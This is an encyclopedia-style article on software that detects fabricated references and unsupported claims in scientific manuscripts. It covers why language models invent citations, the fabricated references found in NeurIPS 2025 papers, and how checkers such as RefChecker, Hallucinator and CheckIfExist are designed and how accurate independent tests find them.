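# Automated detection of fabricated references and unsupported claims in scientific manuscripts

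## What goes wrong with references and claims, and how detection is scored

Automated detection of fabricated references and unsupported claims is the use of computer programs to find scientific manuscripts that misstate the evidence behind them. Some programs look up each entry in a bibliography to check that the work exists. Others compare a sentence with the article it cites or with the manuscript's own tables, or search for signs that a business produced the manuscript for sale. Such checks have become more necessary as more people use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models can write convincing references to works that don't exist. In a survey of 94 researchers reported in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 87.2% said that they used AI tools in their work.

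### What a reference does and why reviewers rarely look it up

A reference is an entry in a paper's bibliography that identifies another work. The citing claim is the sentence or clause that the reference should support. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, lists three functions of a reference: it offers evidence that earlier work exists and found what the author says it found, lets readers trace a finding back to its data and methods, and gives credit. If a paper calls a drug safe "as earlier trials showed", the claim depends on trials that its authors did not run. If those trials do not exist or found something else, the claim is unsupported.

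Peer reviewers seldom test this link. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 reviewers in AI and in human-computer interaction. Most gave references a lower priority than other parts of the review, such as judging novelty. They opened a cited work when the paper's main argument depended on it, or when they hoped to learn something from it. They were short of time, and one considered checking the literature mainly the authors' job. Another estimated that 90% of references cannot be verified by a reviewer from outside the field.

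Conferences give reviewers little guidance on checking references. Fang and colleagues read the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six conferences, and none explained how to judge whether a reference supports its claim. Only ICLR, a machine-learning conference, encouraged reviewers to look up cited work. Reviewers also have more references to check than they used to. The average paper at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, had about 15 references in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024.

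In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of the 30 reviewers who responded said they did not check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting reference records into their papers unchecked. The samples were small, and the real figures are probably worse because people tend to overstate their diligence in such surveys. Thorough checking is also slow. Sixteen people needed about a month to check 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' program had flagged as suspect.

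### Four failures

The programs check for four kinds of failure. A hypothetical manuscript reporting a trial of a walking programme for people over 75 can illustrate each one.

- A fabricated reference identifies a work that does not exist. The bibliography lists an article on walking speed and falls, complete with authors, journal and page numbers, but no such article ever appeared. Many researchers call this a "hallucinated citation". If the entry joins parts of a real work to invented ones, for example a real title to made-up authors, it is a chimeric reference.
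- A miscitation is a reference to a real work that does not support the citing claim. The manuscript states that regular walking halves the number of falls and cites a real trial, but that trial measured only walking speed.
- A claim can also lack support in the paper's own data. The abstract reports that the programme prevented falls, while the results table shows 31 falls among 100 walkers and 32 among 100 people who did not take part.
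- A paper-mill manuscript comes from a business that produces papers, often with invented data, and sells authorship of them. In this version the trial never took place, and the four doctors on the author list bought their places and have never met.

Fabricated references and unsupported claims do not always occur together. A paper mill's manuscript can have a flawless bibliography, and the report of a careful trial can include a fabricated reference in its introduction.

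Miscitation is much older than language models. A short letter from 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotic drugs and had no history of addiction. Later authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. Fang and colleagues point to a 2017 analysis in which fewer than 20% of the citing papers acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients. A program that only checks that cited works exist would pass all of those references, because the letter is real.

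"Fabricated" describes the reference, not the intent of the person who submitted it. An author may have invented the entry, accepted it from a chatbot without checking it, or copied it from someone else's bibliography. Ansari could not determine intent in any of the cases studied, and Xu and colleagues warn that an invalid reference is not in itself evidence of intent.

### How a language model comes to invent a reference

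Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title and year. The titles were plausible for a computer scientist, but none of the titles or years was correct.

A language model learns to predict the next words in a large body of text. References in that text follow the same format so often that the model reproduces the format almost perfectly. But who wrote an article and which volume it appeared in are facts specific to that article. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses references as an example of such arbitrary facts, which a model cannot derive from any rule if they were not in its training data.

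*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematical version of the argument. Any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, by accepting those to which it assigns a probability above a certain threshold. The paper proves that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus correction terms that are usually small. The classifier must often misjudge facts that follow no pattern, so the model will generate errors even if every sentence in its training text was true. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model would be expected to invent answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. National capitals cause few errors because they appear repeatedly. By the same reasoning,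 a model should invent details more often for an obscure article, which its training text rarely mentions, than for a famous one.

That result covers only the initial stage of training. Developers then train models further, partly to reduce such errors, but most of the tests they use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

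Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested the link between a paper's fame and the accuracy of generated references to it by asking GPT-4.1, without search, for 100 references across twenty computer science topics. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Accuracy rose with the paper's citation count, and above roughly 1,200 citations the model reproduced most records nearly word for word. It got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than co-authors and journals. When Niimi asked the same model about a marketing method, it produced a reference that seemed to combine some authors from one real study, the opening of the title from another and the journal from a third. The sample is small and covers one model, but the pattern matches what the theory predicts.

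Whether a model supplies references, and how many of them it invents, also depends on the prompt. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that none of the ten commercial models tested produced formal references unless the user asked for them. Xu and colleagues found that 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of the references they supplied, but the prompt demanded an exact number of references and forbade an empty answer. Xu and colleagues present these rates as a controlled baseline that may not match everyday use.

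A model with web search can find the real article and still get its bibliographic details wrong. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three search-enabled models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the full bibliographic record. The models searched in 97.4% of cases. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the records were right in every field. Accuracy per field was 92.7% for famous papers and 65.0% for recent ones, most of them too new for the models to have memorised.

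Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that a model often finds the right paper and then rebuilds its details from memory instead of copying them. They could not confirm this because the companies' interfaces do not show where each field came from. Most of the errors were mild. Missing fields, such as the issue number, outnumbered invented ones by more than five to one, and a reader could usually still find the paper. When the researchers fetched the record from a bibliographic database and had the model correct its draft against that record, the share of fully correct records rose to 78.3%.

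### The 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS 2025

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its reference checker over most of the papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 fabricated references from 53 of those papers, each with a note on what did and did not match. Ansari then sorted the 100 references by hand according to their most prominent fault.

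| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication: no part matches a real work | 66 | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", with a false DOI |
| Partial corruption: real and invented details together | 27 | Nine engineers who did publish together in 2020, under a title that is not theirs |
| Hijacked identifier: a working code that belongs to another paper | 4 | An arXiv number that opens an unrelated article |
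| Placeholder: a template left unfilled | 2 | An author called "Firstname Lastname" |
| Semantic: a fitting title that does not exist | 1 | A study of GPT-2 credited to a researcher who wrote on similar subjects |

Ansari found several faults in each of the 100 references, largely because the coding procedure gave every reference both a primary and a secondary fault. Ansari was the only coder. The most common secondary fault, in 63 cases, was a title that sounds right for the field, which is true of almost any title a language model makes up. The identifier faults are more informative. Besides the four references in the table, 29 had a hijacked identifier as their secondary fault. An identifier is a permanent code for a work, such as a DOI, and a reviewer who follows a hijacked one arrives at a genuine paper and may look no further. A check therefore has to establish that the title, authors,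 venue, year and identifier all belong to the same work.

The line between total fabrication and partial corruption is also less clear than it appears from the counts. Ansari treats a reference to a paper called "Mineclip" as a total fabrication with a hijacked identifier. The authors who cited it told GPTZero that the entry was a mistake for a real paper, which has the same first author and a title beginning "Mine your own view", so it was probably a corrupted version of a real reference.

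Another invented reference, on computer vision, may simply have carried over from an earlier draft of the NeurIPS paper that cites it. Ansari traced the reference to an earlier preprint and suggested that a language model had learned the error from its training text. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper are both named NFL-BA and describe the same method.

### How detection is scored

A reference checker is a program that tests whether the entries in a bibliography correspond to real works. It flags entries that look wrong. Shmatko and colleagues note that many archival documents and unpublished works have no match online, so a person still has to confirm each flag.

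Suppose that a checker examines 1,000 references, of which 40 are fabricated, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Real | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from the counts:

- The base rate is the share of bad items among everything checked: 40 of 1,000, or 4%.
- Recall is the share of bad items that the checker flags: 36 of 40, or 90%.
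- The false positive rate is the share of good items that it wrongly flags: 48 of 960, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly bad: 36 of 84, or 43%.

The false positive rate differs from the share of flags that are wrong, though the two are easily confused. Here the false positive rate is only 5%, but 57% of the flagged references are real, because real references greatly outnumber fabricated ones. The same measures apply to the other three failures, where the item being checked is a citing claim, a result or a whole manuscript.

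A single measure is not enough to judge a detector. For example, a program that flagged every reference would have perfect recall but be useless. GPTZero states that its checker catches 99 of 100 flawed references, but it describes the false positive rate only as "higher", so readers can't work out how many of its flags an editor would have to dismiss.

All four numbers also depend on what the evaluator counts as bad. One of the 100 NeurIPS references gives the correct title of a real paper but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone who did not write it and names the wrong conference. GPTZero counts it as a hallucination because its definition covers added and dropped authors and excludes only slips a human might plausibly make, such as misspellings and dead links. An evaluator who checked only whether the cited work exists would count the same reference as good, and would count it as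 an error if a checker flagged it.

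## How a program checks whether a reference exists

A reference checker finds an entry in the bibliography, looks the work up in a bibliographic index (a searchable database of published works) and compares the entry's details with the index record. An error at any of these steps can cause the checker to flag a real work as invented or miss an invented one.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", by Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, appeared in 2016 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. A manuscript might cite this paper but name the first author as Jian He and give a DOI that ends in 91 instead of 90. Russinovich's documentation for RefChecker, a reference-checking program, shows both mistakes in sample output.

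### Extracting the entry and splitting it into fields

Most checkers start from a PDF, which stores characters and their positions on the page but usually doesn't mark where one reference ends and the next begins. The program has to find the reference list, rejoin entries that run over a line or page break, and label each entry's title, authors, year, journal or conference, and identifier.

Programs label these parts in different ways. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents a checker that uses a small neural network to tag each word with one of 18 labels, such as author, journal or pages. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests a checker that uses a language model to label the parts. This checker is available on AtomGPT, a website of AI tools for materials science.

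Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, tried existing tools for extracting references for their checker, Hallucinator, and found none reliable. It was often unclear where the author list ended and the title began, and some manuscripts used a format of their own. They ended up using custom rules for 20 reference formats. To improve the rules, they download recent papers from the preprint server arXiv as both PDF and LaTeX source, the typesetting files behind many papers in mathematics and computer science. An AI coding agent then adjusts the rules until the references extracted from the PDF match those in the source.

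A checker that receives the source files can skip most of this work, because those files often include a BibTeX file in which every field is already labeled. Hallucinator, RefChecker and the web-based checker CheckIfExist all accept BibTeX. But Sakai and colleagues point out that a checker rarely gets such files.

Poor extraction can account for a large share of the references a checker fails to match. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a study of AI survey papers, 939 of 5,514 references had no match. The study attributes 78.5% of these to parsing failures and 16.4% to DOIs that did not resolve. The remaining 5.1% resembled no indexed work. The 78.5% figure is probably too high because it covers unmatched references that were at least 25% similar to a real record, and a fabricated title modelled on a real one would easily reach that level.

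Language models handle unusual formats better, but they make their own errors. Neralla and colleagues warn that a model can extract the same entry slightly differently on each run, which can change the search and sometimes the verdict. Russinovich cautions that GPT-4o may invent DOIs during extraction, in which case the checker itself would introduce the fabrication.

### Looking the work up

If the entry has an identifier, the program resolves it by fetching the record registered under that code. The DOI in the example works, but its record has the title of a different paper from the same conference. Stringhini and Blackburn added identifier lookups to Hallucinator because they kept finding fabricated references with correct details but a DOI or arXiv number that belonged to another paper. A mismatch does not prove fabrication, because it can also come from a typing error, such as the one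 mistyped digit in the example.

Chris Graf, research integrity director at the publisher Springer Nature, told Retraction Watch that references often lack DOIs and that simple tools can produce false positives.

The program then searches by title, usually in several indexes. Crossref holds records for more than 140 million works with DOIs. Semantic Scholar covers more than 200 million papers, and OpenAlex combines records from Crossref, PubMed, arXiv and other sources. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) notes that Crossref may lack preprints, older publications and regional journals. OpenAlex covers more non-English work, but the quality of its records varies.

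How much each index contributes depends on the field. In a sample run of Hallucinator, the computer science index DBLP matched 1,941 of 2,641 references. No other index matched more than 158, and OpenAlex was out of service that day. A general web search matched 66 of the 169 references the program sent to it.

A title search can miss a real paper if the cited title contains a typo. According to the documentation of *MCP Refchecker*, an add-on to RefChecker, Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar search by keyword. If an author types "Atention Is All You Need", the misspelled word is not in the index, so the search may not return the real paper. When that happens, no scoring rule can help, even though the titles differ by only one letter, because the program doesn't have the real title to compare.

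Some works are in none of these indexes. Stringhini and Blackburn had trouble with technical reports and with fields such as law and social science, where some publishers' papers do not appear in any online index they could query. Books can also be missing, so *HaRC*, a checker for BibTeX files, searches the Open Library catalogue for them by title or ISBN. According to SourcePulse's summary of its documentation, the program *hallucinator* deliberately skips some references, such as web addresses and very short titles. A translated title can also prevent a match, because the index may list the work only in its original language.

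Google Scholar has the widest coverage, according to Stringhini and Blackburn, but it blocks automated queries. Hallucinator therefore gives the user a Google Scholar link for each suspect reference.

A failed search is weak evidence that a work does not exist. The evidence is stronger if the reference says where the work was published and the work isn't there. Research Information's *The fake citation landscape* discusses a reference to "Momentum-space topology in materials", supposedly in volume 12 of *Nature Communications*. The named author has published in that journal on related topics, so an expert could easily believe the reference. Searching for the title and checking the stated volume and page shows that there is no such article.

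Some checkers also have a separate label for works they cannot be expected to find. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a program that labels each reference validated, suspicious or "unvalidatable", a category that includes unpublished manuscripts.

Indexes also limit how fast a program can send queries. CheckIfExist waits 800 milliseconds between references, which adds up to about a minute of waiting for a bibliography of 80 entries. RefChecker takes 5 to 10 seconds per reference without a Semantic Scholar access key and 1 to 2 seconds with one. More seriously, when Semantic Scholar rejects a query because of heavy traffic, the AtomGPT checker finds no candidates and gives the reference a score of zero, as if the work did not exist.

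### Scoring the title

Titles in bibliographies often differ slightly from those in the index, so most checkers accept a close match. A common measure starts from the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other:

similarity = 100 × (1 − edit distance / length of the longer string)

Suppose a manuscript cites "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" as "Deep Residual Networks for Image Recognition". The program first converts both titles to lower case and removes punctuation. Both are 44 characters long, counting spaces, and differ only in the third word. "Learning" and "networks" have eight letters each and match only in the second, so the edit distance is 7. The similarity is 100 × (1 − 7/44), or 84.1.

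The program accepts a title whose score reaches a chosen threshold. The table compares two thresholds, using the same paper and, in the last row, Ansari's study of the NeurIPS references.

| Title in the reference | Title in the index | Edits / length | Score | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Residual Learning for Image Recogniton | Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition | 1 / 44 | 97.7 | Accepted | Accepted |
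| Deep Residual Networks for Image Recognition | Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition | 7 / 44 | 84.1 | Accepted | Flagged |
| Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review | The same title plus a subtitle (68 characters, counting the space before it) | 68 / 107 | 36.4 | Flagged | Flagged |

The second row shows the trade-off. A threshold of 90 produces a false flag if an author misremembered the title of a real paper. A threshold of 80 lets a fabricated reference through if a language model reworded a real title and attached invented authors. The program cannot tell from the title alone which happened.

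The last row shows a common, harmless omission, but it scores far lower than the altered title. A threshold low enough to accept it would also accept many pairs of largely unrelated titles. It is better to compare the part before the colon separately. Stringhini and Blackburn also describe the reverse case, in which the index lists only the main title and the manuscript includes the subtitle.

HalluCiteChecker uses a similarity threshold of 90 out of 100. That allows four edits in a title of 44 characters but ten in a title of 100, which is enough to replace a whole word. The score also depends on the formula. The pipeline in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* divides the number of words that two titles share by the number of different words in both. "Deep Residual Networks for Image Recognition" then scores only 71 against the real title, "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", because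 they share five of seven words.

Many of the references that fall below such thresholds are real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, found that most of the suspicious references had mismatched metadata, were valid variants or contained ordinary irregularities.

### Comparing the authors

Checkers differ in how much weight they give to author names. HalluCiteChecker matches on the title alone. Sakai and colleagues argue that titles are distinctive and usually appear in full, whereas bibliographies shorten author names to initials or "et al." and abbreviate venues. The title is therefore a good key for finding a record, but a checker that compares only titles will accept any chimeric reference with a real title.

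Neralla and colleagues measured what each field contributes by running the AtomGPT checker on the 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS 2025, comparing each reference with the most similar real paper the checker could find. Title similarity averaged 62.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, and many titles scored close to 100. Author similarity averaged only 8.0 in the 78 references from which the checker could extract author names. Most of the fabricated references had a plausible title and listed people who had written no such paper, so comparing author names was the most useful check for detecting them.

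The AtomGPT checker nevertheless gives the title more weight. It combines the fields as follows:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

The program labels a reference "verified" if it scores 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to below 80, and "likely hallucinated" below 60. The author score is the percentage of cited surnames that appear in the real paper's author list. "Jian He" therefore gets full marks in the example, because only his first name is wrong.

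Matching surnames can also make a much worse reference look sound. Stringhini and Blackburn asked ChatGPT for papers on fuzzing, a way of testing software with random inputs. It returned the title of a real paper on a tool called QSYM with five authors, none of whom wrote it. But three of the five surnames, Yun, Kim and Lee, match those of people who did. The AtomGPT formula would give an author score of 60. With an exact title and a matching venue, the total would be 60 + 15 + 15 = 90, and the checker would mark the reference as verified. This problem is likely to be worst where many researchers share a few surnames.

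Missing fields raise the score too. If the program cannot extract the authors or the venue, it uses the title score for the missing field. A fabricated reference with a real title and no readable authors or venue therefore scores 100. If only the venue is missing, a reference with an exact title and one correct surname out of three scores 83.3. Neralla and colleagues suggest giving authors more weight or not letting a reference pass if its authors do not match.

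CheckIfExist is stricter about authors. If the title scores above 80 and the authors score below 90, it lowers the title score by half the author score's shortfall from 100. The QSYM reference would start at 100 − 0.5 × (100 − 60) = 80. The program then deducts 20 points for an author mismatch and a further 10 to 20 for each name it flags as invented. It also compares author lists across Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and adds up to 10 points if they agree.

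That cross-check depends on all three indexes having complete records. In Abbonato's published pseudocode, the program confirms only authors who appear in all three and lists everyone else as potentially fabricated. It would therefore flag a real co-author whom one index omits, and it would flag every author if one index returned nothing.

Comparing full names avoids the surname problem but produces many trivial errors. RefChecker's sample output for "Attention Is All You Need", a famous paper on language models, lists 55 errors in 68 references. In one of them, the paper cites "Minh-Thang Luong" and the index has the same person as "Thang Luong".

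Year and venue are less useful because a paper may appear on arXiv one year and at a conference the next, and a conference may have several names. Hallucinator's published version ignores both fields. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes a program that uses a list of alternative names for 17 major AI venues to treat names such as "NIPS" and "NeurIPS" as the same conference. The program also looks for entries that list a conference when only a preprint exists.

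### Passing the hard cases to web search

RefChecker checks whether an entry contains errors separately from whether the work exists. Its first stage uses fixed rules to select references for closer review, including those it cannot find in an index, those whose identifier or web address leads to another work, and those with three or more authors of whom fewer than 60% match. The rules ignore a year that is off by one or a variant venue name.

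In the second stage, a language model searches the web for the title, authors and venue, and rates the reference as likely, uncertain or unlikely to be fabricated. The example would go to this stage because of its DOI. In Russinovich's sample output, the model rates the version with "Jian He" as unlikely to be fabricated, and the program supplies a corrected entry. The model rates another reference, on pruning neural networks, as likely to be fabricated because the search finds no trace of the title and authors, and no such paper in the proceedings of the conference it names.

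RefChecker's documentation also includes an apparent false positive. The program rates a 2024 reference to "Llama guard" by "M. A. Research" as likely fabricated because it found no matching paper in academic databases. Llama Guard is a real safety model from Meta, and the author is probably "Meta AI Research", shortened as if it were a person's name. References to software and organisations' reports often cause this kind of error because they do not fit the format of a journal article.

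Checking references in stages keeps costs down because the program sends the language model only those it could not resolve using the indexes. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, put the cost of scanning one conference's papers at about $0.04 per paper. They counted only nonexistent works and references with substantially wrong author lists, not differences in year, venue or the spelling of names.

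Hallucinator can also fall back on a web search, but without a language model. It marks any result as "found on the Web", a weaker status than a match in an index, because the search confirms the title but not the authors.

A user can also run the whole check through a general chatbot. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, provide two prompts, one for checking whether each work exists and one for comparing its details field by field. The first includes instructions to allow for typos, missing subtitles and translated titles, which a fixed similarity formula handles badly. In a small pilot, Gemini missed one of ten invented works. The title of the missed work closely resembled that of a real publication.

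### Choosing between the designs

| Program | Where it looks | What it compares | What it does with an unmatched reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | Local copies of the ACL Anthology (computational linguistics), arXiv and DBLP | Title | Lists it and can highlight it in the PDF |
| CheckIfExist | Crossref, with Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex as backup | Title, authors, journal and year | Reports low confidence and the problems found |
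| Hallucinator | Nine sources at first, more later | Title, authors, DOI and arXiv number | Searches the web if asked, then leaves it to the user |
| RefChecker | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP and the ACL Anthology | All main fields | Has a language model search the web |
| AtomGPT checker | Semantic Scholar | Title, authors and venue | Gives it a score of zero |

HalluCiteChecker runs entirely offline. Sakai and colleagues chose this design because uploading a confidential manuscript to an outside service may break the rules of peer review. They also avoided generative AI because some conferences restrict its use by reviewers. Running offline also makes the results reproducible, so a conference and an author who use the same version of the database will get the same flags. This helps when the author disputes a rejection.

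Checking against local databases is also fast. On a recent laptop, HalluCiteChecker took about seven seconds per paper, six of them to extract the references from the PDF. Lechowicz, in *Checking Citations Against Authoritative Sources in the AI Era*, describes spending about 40 minutes checking one bibliography by hand. But local databases contain only what someone has put into them. The default set suits a paper on machine translation. If a manuscript reported the trial of a walking programme, HalluCiteChecker would flag most of the medical articles it cited, because they would be missing from that set.

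Live queries cover more fields and more recent work than local copies, but they are subject to delays and outages. Hallucinator uses both approaches. It queries a local copy of DBLP, which answers in about 15 milliseconds, and contacts online services for the rest. *Fictional Bibliographies* (Kleber, 2026) reports that Hallucinator supported 13 sources by June 2026, including one for United States legislation. RefChecker can also use local copies first. Its web search gives it the best chance of finding an obscure report, but the verdict then depends on a language model's judgement and may be harder to reproduce.

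Checkers still often flag genuine references. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on 71 genuine references, and each checker wrongly flagged at least 20.

### Judging a reference by its text alone

A program can also judge a reference without looking anything up. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, M. Z. Naser trained a classifier (a program that learns to sort items into categories) on 69,557 references generated by ten language models. The classifier used 27 features of the text, such as the length of the title, the number of authors, the year and whether the reference had a DOI.

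Naser reports the results as AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUC equals the probability that the classifier gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen bad reference than to a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The best version reached an AUC of 0.876 in cross-validation, in which Naser repeatedly trained it on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth. To see whether it would work on an unfamiliar language model, Naser also trained it on references from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth. The average AUC fell to 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

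No single feature strongly indicated that a reference was hallucinated, but several of the most useful features concerned its authors. References labelled as hallucinated listed an average of 1.81 authors, compared with 2.07 for verified references, and 5% included "et al.", compared with 22% of verified references. They also tended to have more recent dates. A classifier can combine these features, but a person who sees only the result has no particular fact to check.

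The labels are a serious weakness. Naser's lookup pipeline scored each reference from 0 to 100 and labelled everything below 80 as hallucinated. Of the references labelled hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, a range that Naser calls "probable real". A language model with web search examined 75 references from this range and judged 71 to be genuine. More than half of the "hallucinated" training examples were therefore probably real works with imperfect details, so the classifier partly learned to detect imperfect details instead of fabrication. The author signal may also be partly circular, because matching authors contributed 20 of the 100 points behind each label.

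The good references in the training set came from language models too, and an author who exports references from a database may format them quite differently. Naser did not test the classifier on bibliographies from real manuscripts. The classifier would also have trouble detecting a chimeric reference that copies a real paper's authors, year and journal, since only the title would be wrong.

Naser proposes the classifier as a first filter and estimates that it could reduce database lookups by 40% to 60%. This reduction matters less when a lookup takes milliseconds on a local database. Any fabricated reference that the classifier accepts as real would also skip the database lookup, which is more reliable.

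Another of Naser's methods compares the answers of several models. The pipeline found a match for 16.5% of titles that only one model suggested and 95.6% of those that three or more suggested. This method could help an author choosing among suggestions from chatbots. It is less useful to an editor, who receives a finished bibliography and cannot see how the author got the references.

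## How accurate reference checkers are

### An independent test of five programs

Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers, none of which they had built, so they had less reason than a developer to favour one. They verified 104 references from three scholarly documents by hand, judged 71 genuine and 33 problematic, and compared these verdicts with each checker's flags. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

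| Program | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 75% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 28% | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, but it flagged half of the genuine ones, so 36 of its 68 flags were false alarms. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problematic references. The flags from HalRef (Hallucinated Reference Finder), which searches four indexes, were no better than chance. Its precision was 31%, and flagging every reference would have given 32%, because 33 of the 104 references were problematic.

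"Problematic" references included fabricated ones, real works cited with a wrong title, author, venue or DOI, references that Badalova and Mayr could not verify, and errors in publication status, such as citing a preprint as a published article. This broad definition partly explains HalluCiteChecker's low recall, because the tool compares only titles and so accepts a reference with the right title and the wrong authors.

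The definition also affects the false positive rate. Under Russinovich and colleagues' narrower definition, RefChecker usually flagged fewer than 1% of the references in conference papers. Since nearly all references in such papers are genuine, the false positive rate in that scan cannot have been much above 1%, compared with 51% in Badalova and Mayr's test. RefChecker also issues warnings and metadata errors, and Badalova and Mayr do not specify which of these they counted as flags. The conference papers also came from AI and computer security, fields that RefChecker's indexes cover well.

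The test used only 104 references. One document supplied 65 of them, including 26 of the 33 problematic ones, so a single badly extracted PDF could have changed the results considerably. Even if the references were independent, the 95% confidence interval for RefChecker's false positive rate would run from 39% to 62%. RefChecker and CheckIfExist differed by one problematic reference and two genuine ones. The programs also received different inputs because they accept different file formats. The test is good evidence that false flags are common, but it doesn't show which of the better programs is best.

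### What an audit's 17% rate measured

False flags can also distort estimates of how common fabrication is. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) drew sweeping conclusions from the audit of 50 AI survey papers described earlier, in which a program could not match 939 of 5,514 references (17.0%) to any online record. İlter called these "phantom" citations, concluded that nearly one in five references led nowhere, and blamed AI tools that find a real title but invent its identifier. İlter also projected that if each generation of surveys cited the one before, fewer than half of all references would be verifiable after four generations.

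The 17% is not a fabrication rate, because İlter classed only 48 of the 939 phantoms (0.9% of all references) as pure hallucinations. Even for those 48, the method could not show that the works did not exist.

The method had four weaknesses. The first three could make real references look invented, and the fourth could hide fabricated ones.

- **Damaged text.** When PDF extraction ran words together or garbled a title, the search compared the damaged text with the index. İlter attributed more than three quarters of the phantoms to such damage, but still counted them in the 17%.
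- **Cut-off identifiers.** Another 154 references had a DOI that did not resolve, which İlter took as evidence that AI tools had invented it. In 29 of these cases, the program had kept only the first few characters of an arXiv DOI. Four DOIs for computational linguistics papers were also cut short. The program recorded no title match for any of the 154, so a damaged DOI was enough to make a real reference a phantom.
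- **Treating a failed search as proof of absence.** The program searched Crossref and Semantic Scholar, but AI surveys also cite blogs, technical reports and code repositories, which those indexes often lack. The 48 supposed pure hallucinations were references that resembled no record, and some may be real works of this kind. İlter acknowledges that the method cannot tell an unindexed work from one that does not exist.
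- **Accepting any identifier that worked.** If a DOI opened a page, the program marked the reference as valid without comparing its title or authors with the record. A fabricated reference with a hijacked identifier would therefore pass. The title search ignored authors as well, so a real title with invented authors would also pass.

By İlter's own classification, the program's precision as a detector of fabricated references was at most about 5%. The paper's 95% confidence interval, from 16.0% to 18.0%, accounted for sampling variation but not for the program misreading its input. İlter argued that the 17% estimate was probably too low and offered an adjusted figure of 26.7%, assuming that 30% of the references with inconclusive results were also invalid.

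The paper also recommended that journals and conferences issue a warning when more than about 5% of a manuscript's references fail to resolve. By the program's own count, more than three quarters of the 50 papers would have received that warning.

### What developers report

Developers' own results look much better than Badalova and Mayr's, but they come from different kinds of test. Neralla and colleagues tested the AtomGPT checker only on fabricated references. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a checker that uses several language-model agents to extract each reference, search for it and judge the match. In *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, Shmatko and Esau tested GPTZero's commercial product.

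| Program | Bad references in the test | Caught | Genuine references in the test | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtomGPT checker | 100 from NeurIPS 2025 papers | 94 (94%) | None | Not measured |
| CiteAudit | 467 found in real manuscripts | 467 (100%) | 2,889 | 100 (3.5%) |
| GPTZero | 52 from its own investigations | 49 (94.2%) | 419 from peer-reviewed papers | 2 (0.5%) |

The AtomGPT result measures only recall. The test included no genuine references, so it can't show how many the checker would wrongly flag. The six fabricated references it missed happened to resemble a single real paper in both title and authors. Neralla and colleagues name a balanced test as the most important next step.

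#### CiteAudit

Shi and colleagues report that CiteAudit caught all 467 bad references in the set from real manuscripts and wrongly flagged 100 genuine ones. They give its accuracy as 97.2%, but these counts imply 97.0%. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* repeated the 97.2% figure.

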